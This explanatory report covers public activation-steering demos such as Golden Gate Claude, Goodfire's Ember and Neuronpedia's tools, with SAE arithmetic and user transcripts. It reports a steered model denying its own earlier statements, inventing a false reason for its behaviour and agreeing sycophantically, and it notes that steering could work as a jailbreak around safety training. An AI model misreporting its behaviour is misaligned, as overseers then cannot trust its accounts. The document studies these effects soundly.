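# Public Activation-Steering Demos and What Users Did With Them

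## What activation steering is and which demos let the public try it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers the model computes as it runs, without changing the user's text or the network itself. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside AI models, use it mainly to test their ideas. If they think a certain internal pattern stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, they can strengthen the pattern and see whether the model starts writing about the bridge. Some also see it as a possible way to control models, for instance by making them harder to misuse. Since May 2024, several organisations have let the public try it, in some cases by offering a chat with an already steered model and in others by letting users do the steering themselves.

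### Activations, features and labels

Chatbots run on neural networks that process text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predict the next one. The network processes these tokens in stages called layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that two of the demos use, has 32 layers, each of which produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. They depend on the text, while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same from one conversation to the next.

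A single number in the list tends to respond to many different things, not just to one concept such as cats or San Francisco, as *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains for beginners. The usual account is that concepts correspond to directions in the activations, which are particular combinations of many numbers, and that a model fits in more directions than it has numbers by letting them overlap a little. A feature is a direction that tends to be active when a particular concept is present. This account is still a hypothesis. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the write-up of the interpretability company's first public demo, describes overlapping directions as largely an intuition, with limited evidence outside toy models, though the methods built on it have had some success.

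Researchers find the directions by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, one per feature, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the activation from that list. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and too much feature activity, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with only a few of its many features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The SAEs had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million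 tokens.

An SAE's features have no names. A feature label is a short description written afterwards, usually by another language model. Goodfire collected passages that activated a feature, some strongly and some weakly, and asked Claude what they had in common. Goodfire then scored each label by how well it helped distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that do not.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet has a very accurate label. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, and Templeton and colleagues found that it also activated on pictures of the bridge and descriptions in other languages. It activated more weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Many labels are less reliable. Goodfire found that some of its most influential features activated on punctuation or formatting tokens, and that Claude tended to label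 them as features about those tokens, missing the information they held about the surrounding text. More generally, a label summarises the text that activates a feature, but a user who turns the feature up relies on the label to predict what the model will write.

### Steering a feature, step by step

Write x for the activation at one token and x̂ for the SAE's reconstruction of it. The two differ by an error term ε:

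x = x̂ + ε

The reconstruction is a weighted sum. Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and, at this token, an activity hᵢ, which is zero for nearly all features. With b as a constant that training sets,

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Clamping feature j means replacing its activity hⱼ with a value c of the operator's choosing. Every other term stays put, so the new activation is

x′ = x + (c − hⱼ)dⱼ

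Steering does not change the error term. Feeding the bare reconstruction back into the model would discard everything the SAE had failed to capture, which could make the output worse even without steering. Both Goodfire and Templeton and colleagues keep the error term for this step. The Anthropic researchers made the replacement at every token position, and the remaining layers then ran as usual on the altered numbers. The value c can also be negative, which pushes the model away from the concept, although an encoder never produces a negative activity by itself.

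An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of steering strength. In this example, a model has only three numbers per token and a bridge feature with direction (0, 0, 1) and activity that never exceeds 8 in ordinary text. When a user asks about a tax return, the activation is (12, 16, 0), of which the SAE reconstructs (11, 14, 0) and misses (1, 2, 0). The bridge feature is at zero. Clamping it at 8 gives (12, 16, 8), and clamping it at 80, ten times the usual maximum, gives (12, 16, 80).

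The original activation has a geometric length of 20. The weaker setting raises it only to 21.5, and the result resembles the activation for a text about taxes that mentions a bridge. The stronger setting raises it to 82.5. Llama and most other current models rescale activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. Scaled back to a length of 20, the two steered activations become roughly (11.1, 14.9, 7.4) and (2.9, 3.9, 19.4). At the stronger setting, the part that carried the tax question has shrunk to a quarter of its former size, and the later layers receive a combination that ordinary text does not produce. Real activations have thousands of entries and the feature directions overlap, so a large push along one direction is also a smaller push along its neighbours. Steering at high strength is therefore likely to cause side effects, meaning unintended changes in behaviour.

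The factor of ten in the toy example comes from a real experiment, in which Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature at ten times its maximum and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. For a feature that represents transit infrastructure, they used five times the maximum. They typically had to go beyond the observed range to get an interesting result, and they suspected this was because they changed only one feature, whereas in ordinary text several related features would activate together. At about a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. In the toy example, the tax question would by then have shrunk to 0.3 and 0.4, beside a bridge component of 20. Goodfire was more cautious in its first demo and kept the controls between plus and minus the observed maximum.

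The demos have no common unit for steering strength, so a strength of 10 in one has no fixed equivalent in another. Anthropic's researchers measured it in multiples of a feature's maximum activation, while others scale it to the average size of the activations at the layer they alter.

### Steering vectors, prompts and fine-tuning

Clamping holds a feature at a fixed value whatever the input, while adding a steering vector changes it by a fixed amount. On the tax question, both methods have the same effect because the bridge feature starts at zero. But if the text already mentions the bridge and the feature is at 6, clamping it at 8 adds only 2, while adding a vector of strength 8 raises it to 14.

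A steering vector does not have to come from an SAE. Researchers often average the activations over examples that show a behaviour and subtract the average over examples that lack it. Templeton and colleagues tried this for seven concepts. The resulting vectors worked about as well as SAE features for two concepts and failed to steer usefully for the other five, including secrecy and sycophancy. The comparison favoured the features, because the researchers chose concepts on which feature steering had already worked and used only a handful of examples to compute each vector. They acknowledged that this method might do as well or better with more examples.

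In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a contrast vector from far more material. They had three open models answer 240 questions while playing 275 characters, from editors to ghosts, and then answer the same questions as they normally would. They subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average for the ordinary answers to get a direction that measures how close a model is to its default persona, the helpful assistant. In some experiments they added this vector at every token. For conversations that went astray, they used activation capping, a conditional form of clamping that restricts activations only when they leave a normal range along the axis. Capping is meant to keep activations within their usual range, whereas strongly clamping a single feature pushes them out of it.

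A system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of the conversation. The model processes it like any other text, so the activations change only because the words have changed. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training and produces a different model. With steering, the original model is back as soon as the operator stops adding the extra term. Anthropic drew these distinctions when it launched Golden Gate Claude and called its intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That description fits the intervention, which changes one term in a long sum, but the arithmetic above gives some reason to doubt that the effect on the model's behaviour is equally precise.

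### The public releases

Golden Gate Claude came first, in the same week as *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and put the steered model on its regular chat site for 24 hours. The model mentioned the bridge in most of its answers, and users could not adjust the feature themselves.

Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) announced an open suite of SAEs for language models. A companion demo, Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope* (2024), gave beginners a guided introduction to the internals of one small model, Gemma 2 2B. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia, an open-source interpretability website. The demo page links to the site's general steering tool, where users search for features by label, set a slider for each one and send a message. According to Neuronpedia's documentation, the default model replies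 on the left and the steered model on the right. Users can also use their own vectors and share a chat by link.

Goodfire's preview, released in September 2024, added similar controls to an ordinary chat window. The software identified the features that had contributed most to a reply and let the user adjust them. Goodfire had first filtered out a significant portion of the harmful features. In December 2024, the company released Ember, a paid, larger-scale version for developers as well as researchers, with a much larger model. Users could set a feature's value directly, or describe what they wanted and let a function named Auto Steer choose the features and their strengths, because finding the right ones by hand was hard in a model of that size. Goodfire had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API by February 2026, according to a notice at the top of its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama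 3.3 70B*. The SAEs are still available because Goodfire released them openly, and Neuronpedia lists the one for Llama 3.3 70B.

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) set out to reproduce the Golden Gate experiment with an open model and a different landmark. Louapre works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The demo's code, available on the company's site, reads the chosen features and their strengths from a configuration file, so visitors can chat with the model but can't adjust the steering. The code uses its own version of clamping, which subtracts the activation's existing component along the feature's direction and then adds a fixed amount, so it doesn't need to run the SAE. The AI Weirdness blogger used the demo to collect ideas for April Fools' pranks.

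Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* demo (January 2026) lets users compare an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B with a capped version. It supplies scenarios in which the ordinary model may drift into flattery or worse, and users can also write their own conversations. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) invited users to try to break the capped model and acknowledged that this was possible.

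| Release | Model | Who chose the feature | Who set the strength | Unsteered output beside it | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude (May 2024) | Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | Anthropic | No | No; online for 24 hours |
| Gemma Scope demo and steering tool (July 2024) | Gemma 2 2B | User, by searching labels | User, by slider | Yes | Yes, in November 2026 |
| Goodfire preview (September 2024) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | User, from features that Goodfire's software surfaced | User, up to the observed maximum | Not documented | No; deprecated by February 2026 |
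| Ember (December 2024) | Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B | User or Auto Steer | User or Auto Steer | Not documented | No; deprecated by February 2026, SAEs released openly |
| Eiffel Tower Llama (November 2025) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Louapre | Louapre | Not documented | Running in December 2025 |
| Assistant Axis (January 2026) | Llama 3.3 70B | Lu and colleagues (a contrast vector) | Lu and colleagues (a cap) | Yes | Yes, in November 2026 |

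Less well-known releases include Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers a larger Google model and directs newcomers to the original demo. There is also a Ramp Labs tool that shows a steered reply together with a baseline.

Seeing the steered and unsteered replies side by side helps a user judge what steering changed, rather than guess at the unsteered reply. A chatbot's replies vary between attempts, and a question about a weekend in California may well bring up the Golden Gate Bridge without any steering. Availability also matters because it lets users repeat a conversation. Anyone can do this on Neuronpedia, with the same steering strength and random seed, but users had only one day with Golden Gate Claude, and Anthropic has never released the weights of the underlying model.

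There are four kinds of evidence about the results. Users left transcripts, screenshots and impressions. Operators reported what they saw while building and running their demos. Researchers have scored steering on benchmarks, which apply it to a standard set of requests and can compare the result with asking the same model for the same change in words (a prompting baseline). Researchers have also given steering controls to recruited participants and recorded what they did.

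## User transcripts and impressions of Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic opened Golden Gate Claude to the public on 23 May 2024, two days after publishing the research behind it. In the announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the company told visitors to click a bridge logo on the right of Claude's usual chat page to ask the steered model anything they liked.

Anthropic said it released Golden Gate Claude to "let people see the impact our interpretability work can have". It wrote that finding and altering features had made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work, and that the same technique could change the strength of features related to deception, criminal activity or dangerous code. It called the release a research demonstration only and warned that the model might behave in unexpected, even jarring ways. It also warned users under every reply not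 to expect "reasonable" responses.

Anthropic described three typical conversations. If a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write one about a car that longs to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. If asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably describe the bridge.

Anthropic does not appear to have published any usage data. The announcement doesn't include the number of visitors or conversations, a sample of the logs, or the steering strength. The surviving evidence is what users chose to post, and people are more likely to post funny or strange replies. In an interview later that year, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Anthropic's chief executive made a similar point about complaints, saying he saw a large gap between what people complain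 about loudly on social media and what most users care about.

### Ordinary requests

The simplest way to try the model was to ask for something unrelated and see how the bridge came up in the answer. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, did this twice. In one test, described in *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), he asked for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", and the reasons given were the striking orange colour and beautiful suspension cables.

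He also asked for a really tasty recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The reply has a title, a list of quantities and seven numbered steps. Its ordinary ingredients are two cups of flour, two cups of sugar, 16 ounces each of milk and dark chocolate chips, and optional peanuts. But the list starts with a box of Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks and includes a gallon of seawater but no pretzels. In the steps, the cook forms bricks from the dough, crosses above the bridge by hot air balloon or helicopter, and pours the chocolate over the "bridge/brick combination", which stays open to pedestrians.

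Steering damaged these replies to different degrees. The pelican's name, like the advice about the toll, is usable but oddly themed. The recipe is fluent but would not produce pretzels. A test that only counted mentions of the bridge would score both the name and the recipe as successful steering, which is one reason to measure coherence as well.

Other users noticed the damage too. In *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected reactions from social media. One user, Jskf, thought the setting broke the model too much, because it misread questions as well as drifting towards the topic, and wished that Anthropic had provided a slider for the clamped value. In the research paper, Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature at every token. If the demo worked the same way, the clamping also applied to the words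 of the user's question, which could explain the misreadings.

It is hard to tell from a user's report, though, which mistakes the steering caused. Pantsbuild's *Ladies and gentlemen, Golden Gate Claude* preserves a chat among developers of an open-source programming tool. One of them had offered to pass a message on to someone. In its first reply, the model completely misunderstood the offer but did not mention the bridge. In the second attempt, it misunderstood the offer in the same way, then quickly changed the subject to the Golden Gate. In the third, it stayed on the subject longer and acknowledged that they were talking about a man named Josh before returning to the bridge. The developer was surprised at how much the answers varied between attempts.

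Steering may not have caused the model to misread its user here. The developer had missed the logo and started in ordinary Claude by mistake, and the first reply may well come from that conversation. If so, the unsteered model also misunderstood the offer, and steering added only the change of subject.

### Issa Rice's game

Some users questioned the model about its fixation, and some tried to make it stop. Issa Rice did both and, under the username riceissa, posted the conversation as *golden gate claude, round 1* on 24 May 2024. The model replies 15 times, first welcoming the user to the Golden Gate Bridge on a beautiful spring day.

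When Rice asked the model who it was, it identified itself as Claude, an AI made by Anthropic without a physical form, and added that it was particularly fascinated by the Golden Gate Bridge. In the research paper's best-known result, the model identified itself as the bridge. The demo may have used a lower strength, or the answer may have varied between attempts.

Rice then asked why the model was obsessed with the bridge. It replied that it was not, since an AI has no particular obsessions, and that its role was to provide information about notable landmarks. When Rice asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it answered, "You're absolutely right, I don't actually keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge," though Rice had not said this. It claimed that its first reply had only described views of the bridge, without mentioning the bridge itself. It said it had then decided to be whimsical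 and pretend to be in San Francisco, and it offered to stop.

Rice took up the offer and proposed a game in which the model would not mention San Francisco or the Golden Gate Bridge for its next ten replies. The model promised not to mention "the iconic San Francisco bridge" and suggested playing with other landmarks. When Rice insisted on the original terms, the model restated the rule more or less correctly, naming San Francisco again as it did so.

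Rice then asked how it was doing. The model replied that it had worried about the low fog that morning but the skies had cleared, and it mentioned the bay area's marine winds. This was the closest it came to keeping the rule. When Rice asked again who it was, it claimed it could recreate San Francisco's landmarks digitally and said it would try to answer without mentioning "the massive bridge". Rice declared the game lost. The model conceded and promised to stop avoiding the subject and to be more obedient in future.

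The model promised to be extra careful in the second round. Rice asked where it was located. It said it could not answer because that would involve discussing the iconic bridge, then offered the bright orange colour and the churning fog as hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco. When Rice asked why it had mentioned San Francisco, the model denied having done so in this round. Rice ruled that denying it was there also counted as a mention. The model admitted defeat, said the bridge was harder to avoid than it had expected, and asked for another try.

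Rice asked the model again where it was, and this time it described a misty stretch of the Pacific coast, with the Golden Gate Bridge rising majestically to the west. When Rice pointed out the mention, the model wrote that since it couldn't avoid the bridge, it supposed it should embrace it.

### Did the steering override the instruction?

During the game, Rice asked the model four neutral questions, one about how it was, one about who it was and two about where it was. The model broke the rule on three of them. This is a fairer measure of how well it played than the count across all 15 replies, 14 of which name the bridge or San Francisco. Some of those 14 came before the game, and others discuss the rule itself, which is hard to do without naming what it forbids.

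Clamping makes such failures likely. Suppose the operator clamps the bridge feature at 80 and an instruction lowers the feature's own activity from 6 to 1. The clamp then adds 79 instead of 74, so the feature still ends up at 80. A steering vector of fixed size would have preserved the difference of 5. Rice's rule may have raised the feature's own activity, since it mentions the bridge, but the clamp would have erased that difference too. If Anthropic used the same clamping in the demo as in the paper, no wording could have lowered the feature's final value.

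An instruction can still work through other features and through the layers after the clamped one, and Rice's rule seems to have had some effect. During the game the model used hints and circumlocutions, and in one reply it mentioned only fog and sea winds. It also kept referring to the rule. The instruction and the steering both seem to have influenced the replies, though the steering was usually stronger.

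Even this reading needs a comparison that Rice did not have, because nobody knows how ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet would have done in the same conversation. Language models sometimes use a word because the user has forbidden it, since the prohibition puts the word into the text they are continuing. Every reply before the game had also been about the bridge, and models tend to continue the themes of a text. A question about location also invites the name of a place.

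A proper test would ask the steered and unsteered models the same neutral questions, with and without the rule, and repeat each combination many times in fresh conversations. If steering completely overrode the rule, the steered model would mention the bridge equally often with and without it. If the rule reduced mentions from nearly all replies to three in four, it would still be having some effect. Repeating the test at several steering strengths would show where the rule starts to fail. Nobody can run this test on the original model now, but an open reproduction such as the Eiffel Tower Llama would allow a similar one.

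### What the model wrote about itself

The model made three denials, each after Rice asked why it was obsessed or why it had mentioned something. It also made three admissions, each after Rice told it that it had lost or had just named the bridge. Four of its replies include the phrase "you're absolutely right". The admissions are weak evidence that the model understood its own condition, because a model with a strong tendency to agree with its user would have made them without that understanding.

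The denials are not straightforward evidence of a lack of insight either. When the model denied having mentioned San Francisco, it was wrong about a reply that was still in the text it was processing, so it could have answered correctly without access to its own activations. Its denial of an obsession is closer to a statement about its internal state, but it also resembles a stock disclaimer, like ordinary Claude's usual answer that it is an AI and has no physical form.

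The remark about being whimsical is more telling because we know its real cause. Anthropic had turned up a feature, and the model explained the result as its own playful decision. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect that researchers later produced on purpose. They put an unlikely word into a Claude model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. If they also added the matching concept to the model's activations before the word, the model said the word was intentional and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Rice's transcript shows that a steered model can give a false explanation of its behaviour, but not how often this happens or whether the model would have given a better explanation if Rice had worded the question differently.

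Controlled experiments suggest that whether a model detects steering depends on the model and on the question it is asked. In a procedure called concept injection, researchers add a steering vector for a concept, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which are newer and larger than the model in the demo, succeeded about 20% of the time across a range of concepts, with almost no false alarms. The paper also describes an experiment by other researchers in which detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work. Rice's messages never told the model that anyone had altered it.

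A "yes" in such a test could have a duller cause. Steering might simply make a model more inclined to answer yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* checks for this with a measure of how far an injection shifts the model towards "yes". To be exact, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses the difference

Δ = [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] with injection − [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] without injection

where a logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word. The researchers compute Δ for the question about injected thoughts and again for a control question that has nothing to do with them. A model that really notices the injection should show a large shift on the first question and almost none on the control. In the smaller open models they tested, the general bias towards "yes" accounted for the whole effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had passed an earlier check of this kind, with no increase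 in affirmative answers to control questions.

Rice had the reverse problem, since the model answered no, but a control question would have helped here too. Rice could have asked the model why it kept mentioning the Eiffel Tower. If the model had denied that in the same words, its denial about the bridge would not have been evidence about its state.

The later work was also much larger in scale. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Another model first sorted the replies by coherence, and garbled, off-topic or hallucinated ones did not count towards the detection rate. The same model then judged whether each remaining reply claimed to detect something and whether the reply named the right concept. Rice had a single conversation, with one concept at one unknown strength. Amodei told Fridman that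 one can talk to a model 10,000 times and still not see some of its behaviours.

### Delight and unease

Most of the people who wrote about the demo enjoyed it. Willison called it "absurdly fun and weird" and, when it went offline, said he would miss it. Kevin Roose, who had covered the research for *The New York Times*, called it the best language model and joked that companies could stop making new ones. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, had been asking for access before the release. Willison still called the demo delightful the following year. Writing about a later Anthropic experiment with drawings, Willison (2025) asked what would happen if someone turned up the bridge feature in that experiment.

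People disagreed about what made Golden Gate Claude so likeable. Amodei told Fridman the release was "kind of half a joke" but illustrated the method. He thought the intervention somehow made the model seem more human than any other version, and said everyone can think of a person with an obsession. Roon liked it for nearly the opposite reason. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Roon wanted advanced AI systems to be extremely competent but have strange obsessions and voices like creaking metal or the ocean wind, and never try to be human.

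Some reactions were uneasy. Fridman heard "a sadness to the focus it had on the Golden Gate Bridge", though he also thought people had quickly fallen in love with the model. Mowshowitz mentioned some people found it a little disturbing to tie Claude up in knots. He had also picked out a harsher example from the research paper, where a feature for slurs made the model alternate between using them and condemning itself for it. A developer in the Pantsbuild chat was alarmed by Anthropic's statement that it was beginning to understand how these models work. They called it a terrifying sentence to read, presumably because it implied how little the company had understood before.

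These reactions show that changing a single feature can alter the personality users perceive, which matters for anyone who wants to steer a product people talk to every day. They are not evidence about whether the model suffered or was sad.

Some of the excitement was probably about steering itself. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought much of the hype came from people who had never heard of the technique and found the idea of a bridge-obsessed model new. He credited Anthropic with steering what he believed was the largest model so far, and with some imaginative and abstract features, but he saw this as a difference of degree. Stephen Casper, another researcher, objected that Anthropic was showing off cherry-picked examples instead of beating other methods. The demo also gave people a point of reference for other chatbots. In May 2025, Kellogg (2025) likened the behaviour of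 xAI's Grok to it in *Bluesky Thread*.

### Ideas for products

Several users wanted to choose the topic the model fixated on. Jonathan Mannhart found it motivating to talk to a model so excited about its subject, and thought this could be an incredible way to learn if he could pick the topic. After reading Jskf's complaint, he agreed that the model was not useful as it stood, and assumed this was intentional. But he was sure that a slider would make it useful, at least for anyone who wanted to learn about the Golden Gate Bridge.

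Mowshowitz took the idea further and imagined custom instructions as sliders for brevity, humour and sycophancy, the last of which he could set below zero. He also wondered about features for expertise and brilliant thought. He suggested that game designers could use steering to build characters and spells, and that another program could read each query, work out which features would improve the answer and adjust them before the model replied. He also thought of using the features without steering, to analyse the tone of a text or a recorded meeting.

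He had doubts about some of this himself. A service could adjust the features in the background based on user feedback, as social media does with its feeds, and he suspected this might create a monster. Anyone with the necessary access could also use the same controls as a powerful jailbreak to get around a model's safety training.

A common prompting trick is to ask a model to write code like John Carmack, a celebrated game programmer, in the hope of getting better code. In *AI interpretability is further along than I thought*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke proposes replacing this prompt with a checkbox in the chat window that boosts the "John Carmack" group of features. Goedecke argues that models learn from text by ordinary people as well as experts, so a prompt that names an expert is an attempt to move the model towards the better part of what it has learned. Boosting the right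 features might do this more effectively. Goedecke considers Golden Gate Claude the best example of feature boosting and a reason to expect a lot from interpretability.

The demo gives these proposals only limited support. It showed that a feature that is active on text about a bridge can make a model write about that bridge. A brevity slider needs a feature that makes replies shorter, which may not be the one that is active when a text discusses brevity. Likewise, a feature that responds to Carmack's name might add anecdotes about him to the code comments without improving the code. Goedecke acknowledged that the labels people give to features are guesses and that the model could be drawing subtler distinctions. Users can also already ask for a short answer or for code in Carmack's style, and none of the posts compared such prompts with steering.

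Within months, Goodfire's preview gave users something close to the slider that Jskf had asked for. Its later Auto Steer function resembled Mowshowitz's idea of software that adjusts the features automatically.

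## What Goodfire reported from its steerable Llama interfaces

Goodfire's September 2024 preview was a chat page where desktop users could talk to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The software listed labeled features as causes of a reply, and users could raise or lower them to see how the replies changed. Goodfire wrote that most interpretability research had reached people only as papers or browsable feature catalogues. It wanted people to learn the technology's strengths and weaknesses by using it.

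Goodfire had to offer a useful selection of features for any conversation from an SAE with many thousands of them, while Anthropic had needed only one good feature for its demo.

### How the preview chose its controls

The SAE worked on the activations at layer 19 of the model's 32. Goodfire trained it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, after trying other material. Training on web pages also produced interesting features, but they transferred less well to chat. Web pages lack the special tokens that mark the structure of a chat, and Goodfire conjectured that many features that control a chatbot's behaviour, such as its style of answering, are active on those tokens.

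Training on a mixture of chats, instructions and web text produced a wider variety of features. Many had a clear meaning, but they seemed to Goodfire much less suitable for steering. It conjectured that features become interpretable before they become good targets for steering, perhaps because the encoder learns faster than the decoder. The encoder determines when a feature is active, which is what its label describes, while the decoder holds the direction in which a slider steers the model. If the decoder does lag, an undertrained feature could have an accurate label and still steer badly.

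Goodfire also gave Claude's labels a harder test. For each feature, it found the ten others with the most similar labels. It then gave a language model the feature's label and four passages, asked it to pick the one that activated the feature, and repeated this ten times. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Goodfire reported that the labels could distinguish even similar features. But the test did not measure what happens when someone turns a feature up. Goodfire suggested that a future labelling system could turn up or remove each feature and describe the effect.

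To decide which features to show, Goodfire estimated how much each one had contributed to a token in the reply. Suppose the model has just written "ocean". To choose that word it gave every possible next token a logit, and Goodfire's measure starts from the difference

L = logit(ocean) − average logit of all tokens

Subtracting the average excludes features that raise the scores of many tokens at once. Goodfire preferred logits to probabilities because a token can become more probable either when its own score rises or when the scores of other tokens fall. A list that mixed the two cases was confusing.

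The software then computed a gradient, which is the rate at which L would change if feature i were slightly more active at position p in the text. It added up the gradients over all positions,

Aᵢ = Σₚ ∂L/∂hᵢ,ₚ

and showed the features with the highest totals. Goodfire found this much more reliable than ranking features by their largest gradient at any one position. An invented example suggests why. A feature with gradients of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 at three positions has a total of 0.7, while one with 0.5, −0.4 and 0 has a total of only 0.1. The second feature has the larger maximum, but if a user raised it at every position, the effects would nearly cancel out.

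A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, here on a single token, whereas moving a slider to its limit makes a large change that affects the whole reply. A high rank was therefore a reason to try a feature, but users could not predict from it how steering the feature would change the reply.

Goodfire limited each feature's setting, in both directions, to the highest value it had seen for that feature in the texts it used for labelling. If that value was 8, users could set the feature anywhere from −8 to 8. If the feature was already at 6, the top setting would add only 2 and the bottom setting would subtract 14. This range kept the model closer to its normal activations than Anthropic's experiments had, but it also ruled out some of the most dramatic effects.

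### What Goodfire noticed when it steered

Goodfire's staff tried many features while building the preview and reported that some steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. They did not give counts or success rates.

Goodfire conjectured that the model spreads some concepts over several layers. If layers before and after layer 19 both contribute to a concept, an SAE at layer 19 captures only the earlier part. Steering changes that part, but the later layers still add the rest. The encoder and decoder conjecture could explain the same observation, since a feature with a poorly learned direction would also do little. Goodfire did not report an experiment to separate the two explanations. One test would be to steer the same concept at several layers at once and see whether the weak features start to work.

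Goodfire also reported what it called echo features, which are active on similar inputs. Its SAE training allows such duplicates because it penalises the sum of feature activities. Two features at 0.5 incur the same penalty as one feature at 1, so the penalty does not favour merging them. Changing one feature was normally enough to strengthen a behaviour that had echoes, but users frequently had to set several features to negative values to suppress it.

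Goodfire thought self-repair might explain the difference. The rest of the network may amplify a feature that a user turns up but restore one that a user removes. The concept may also be spread across several features. If three features with roughly the same direction each carry a third of it, setting one to zero leaves two thirds of the concept, and setting one to minus its maximum still leaves one third. The difference matters because many safety uses involve stopping a behaviour. A user who turned down one feature and saw no change could not conclude that the model lacked a steerable representation of the behaviour.

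Misleading labels could also keep users from finding a useful control. Claude tended to label some influential features as punctuation features, so someone who wanted a friendlier reply would have had little reason to move a slider whose label mentioned commas, even if it was the right one.

### Ember and Auto Steer

Ember let developers control features from their own programs. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025) reports that its SAEs worked on layer 19 of the 8B model and layer 50 of the 70B model, with averages of 91 and 121 active features per token. A program could search the feature labels and set any matching feature to a value. It could also make a change depend on the conversation. In an example from Goodfire's documentation, the program activates five features for talking like a pirate only when a feature for whales exceeds 0.75.

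Auto Steer let users steer the model without searching for features themselves. A user described the desired behaviour, such as "be funny". According to Goodfire's *Auto Steer*, the software then generated examples of text with and without the behaviour, identified the features that best distinguished the two sets, and determined a value for each feature that would encourage the behaviour. It returned a list of these features and values to apply to the model. Users could combine the list with their own changes, and Goodfire advised them to test the result. Two outside evaluations, *Mind the Coherence Gap* and *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), later compared Auto Steer with prompting.

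The first two steps resemble how researchers compute a steering vector from contrasting examples. However, Auto Steer returns a few labelled features instead of one unlabelled direction, so a user can inspect them. But the features that are active when text shows a behaviour are not necessarily the ones that produce it.

Goodfire's most detailed account of the effects of stronger steering covers a single feature, adjusted without Auto Steer. Goodfire asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for pirate speech. Claude scored each reply from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4, a few pirate expressions appeared. At about 0.5, the style shifted completely and the score jumped. At 0.6, most of the facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1, many were wrong, and the model converted some quantities into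 nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, but the score was still high.

Goodfire presented this as a warning about using language models to judge steering. Claude was not checking facts, so it could not detect that steering had damaged the model's recall of them. Goodfire did not know how steering causes this damage. It thought a separate accuracy score would probably solve this problem, but that there might be other, undiscovered ones. The criteria it listed a month later for testing its open SAEs again covered behaviour and relevance to the task, but did not mention accuracy.

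Users notice at once that a reply sounds like a pirate, but they need to know some astronomy to notice and report that it gives the wrong size for the galaxy. The useful range was narrow in this example, since the pirate style appeared at about 0.5 and the first error by 0.6. The example covers only one feature and one question, and the range may be wider for others.

### Features that users could not reach

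Goodfire removed some features before users saw them. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, Thomas McGrath, the company's chief scientist, named three groups: dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features. Goodfire also filtered what users typed and what the model wrote.

For Ember, Goodfire removed about 30% of the features in the smaller model's SAE and 3.5% in the larger one's. These figures include dead features, which are never or almost never active, so they do not show how many features Goodfire considered harmful. Most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of crimes, which the SAE had learned from the chat data. Because Goodfire filtered the features, a lack of misuse reports would be weak evidence of how dangerous unrestricted steering is. Goodfire expected that steering could help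 people get around a model's safety training, and saw this as a way for safety testers to find weaknesses.

### Uses that Goodfire described

Two months after opening the preview, Goodfire published *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (2024), based partly on conversations with unnamed customers. It is a vendor's account of its own product. It recommends that developers keep writing careful prompts and use steering for problems that prompting cannot solve.

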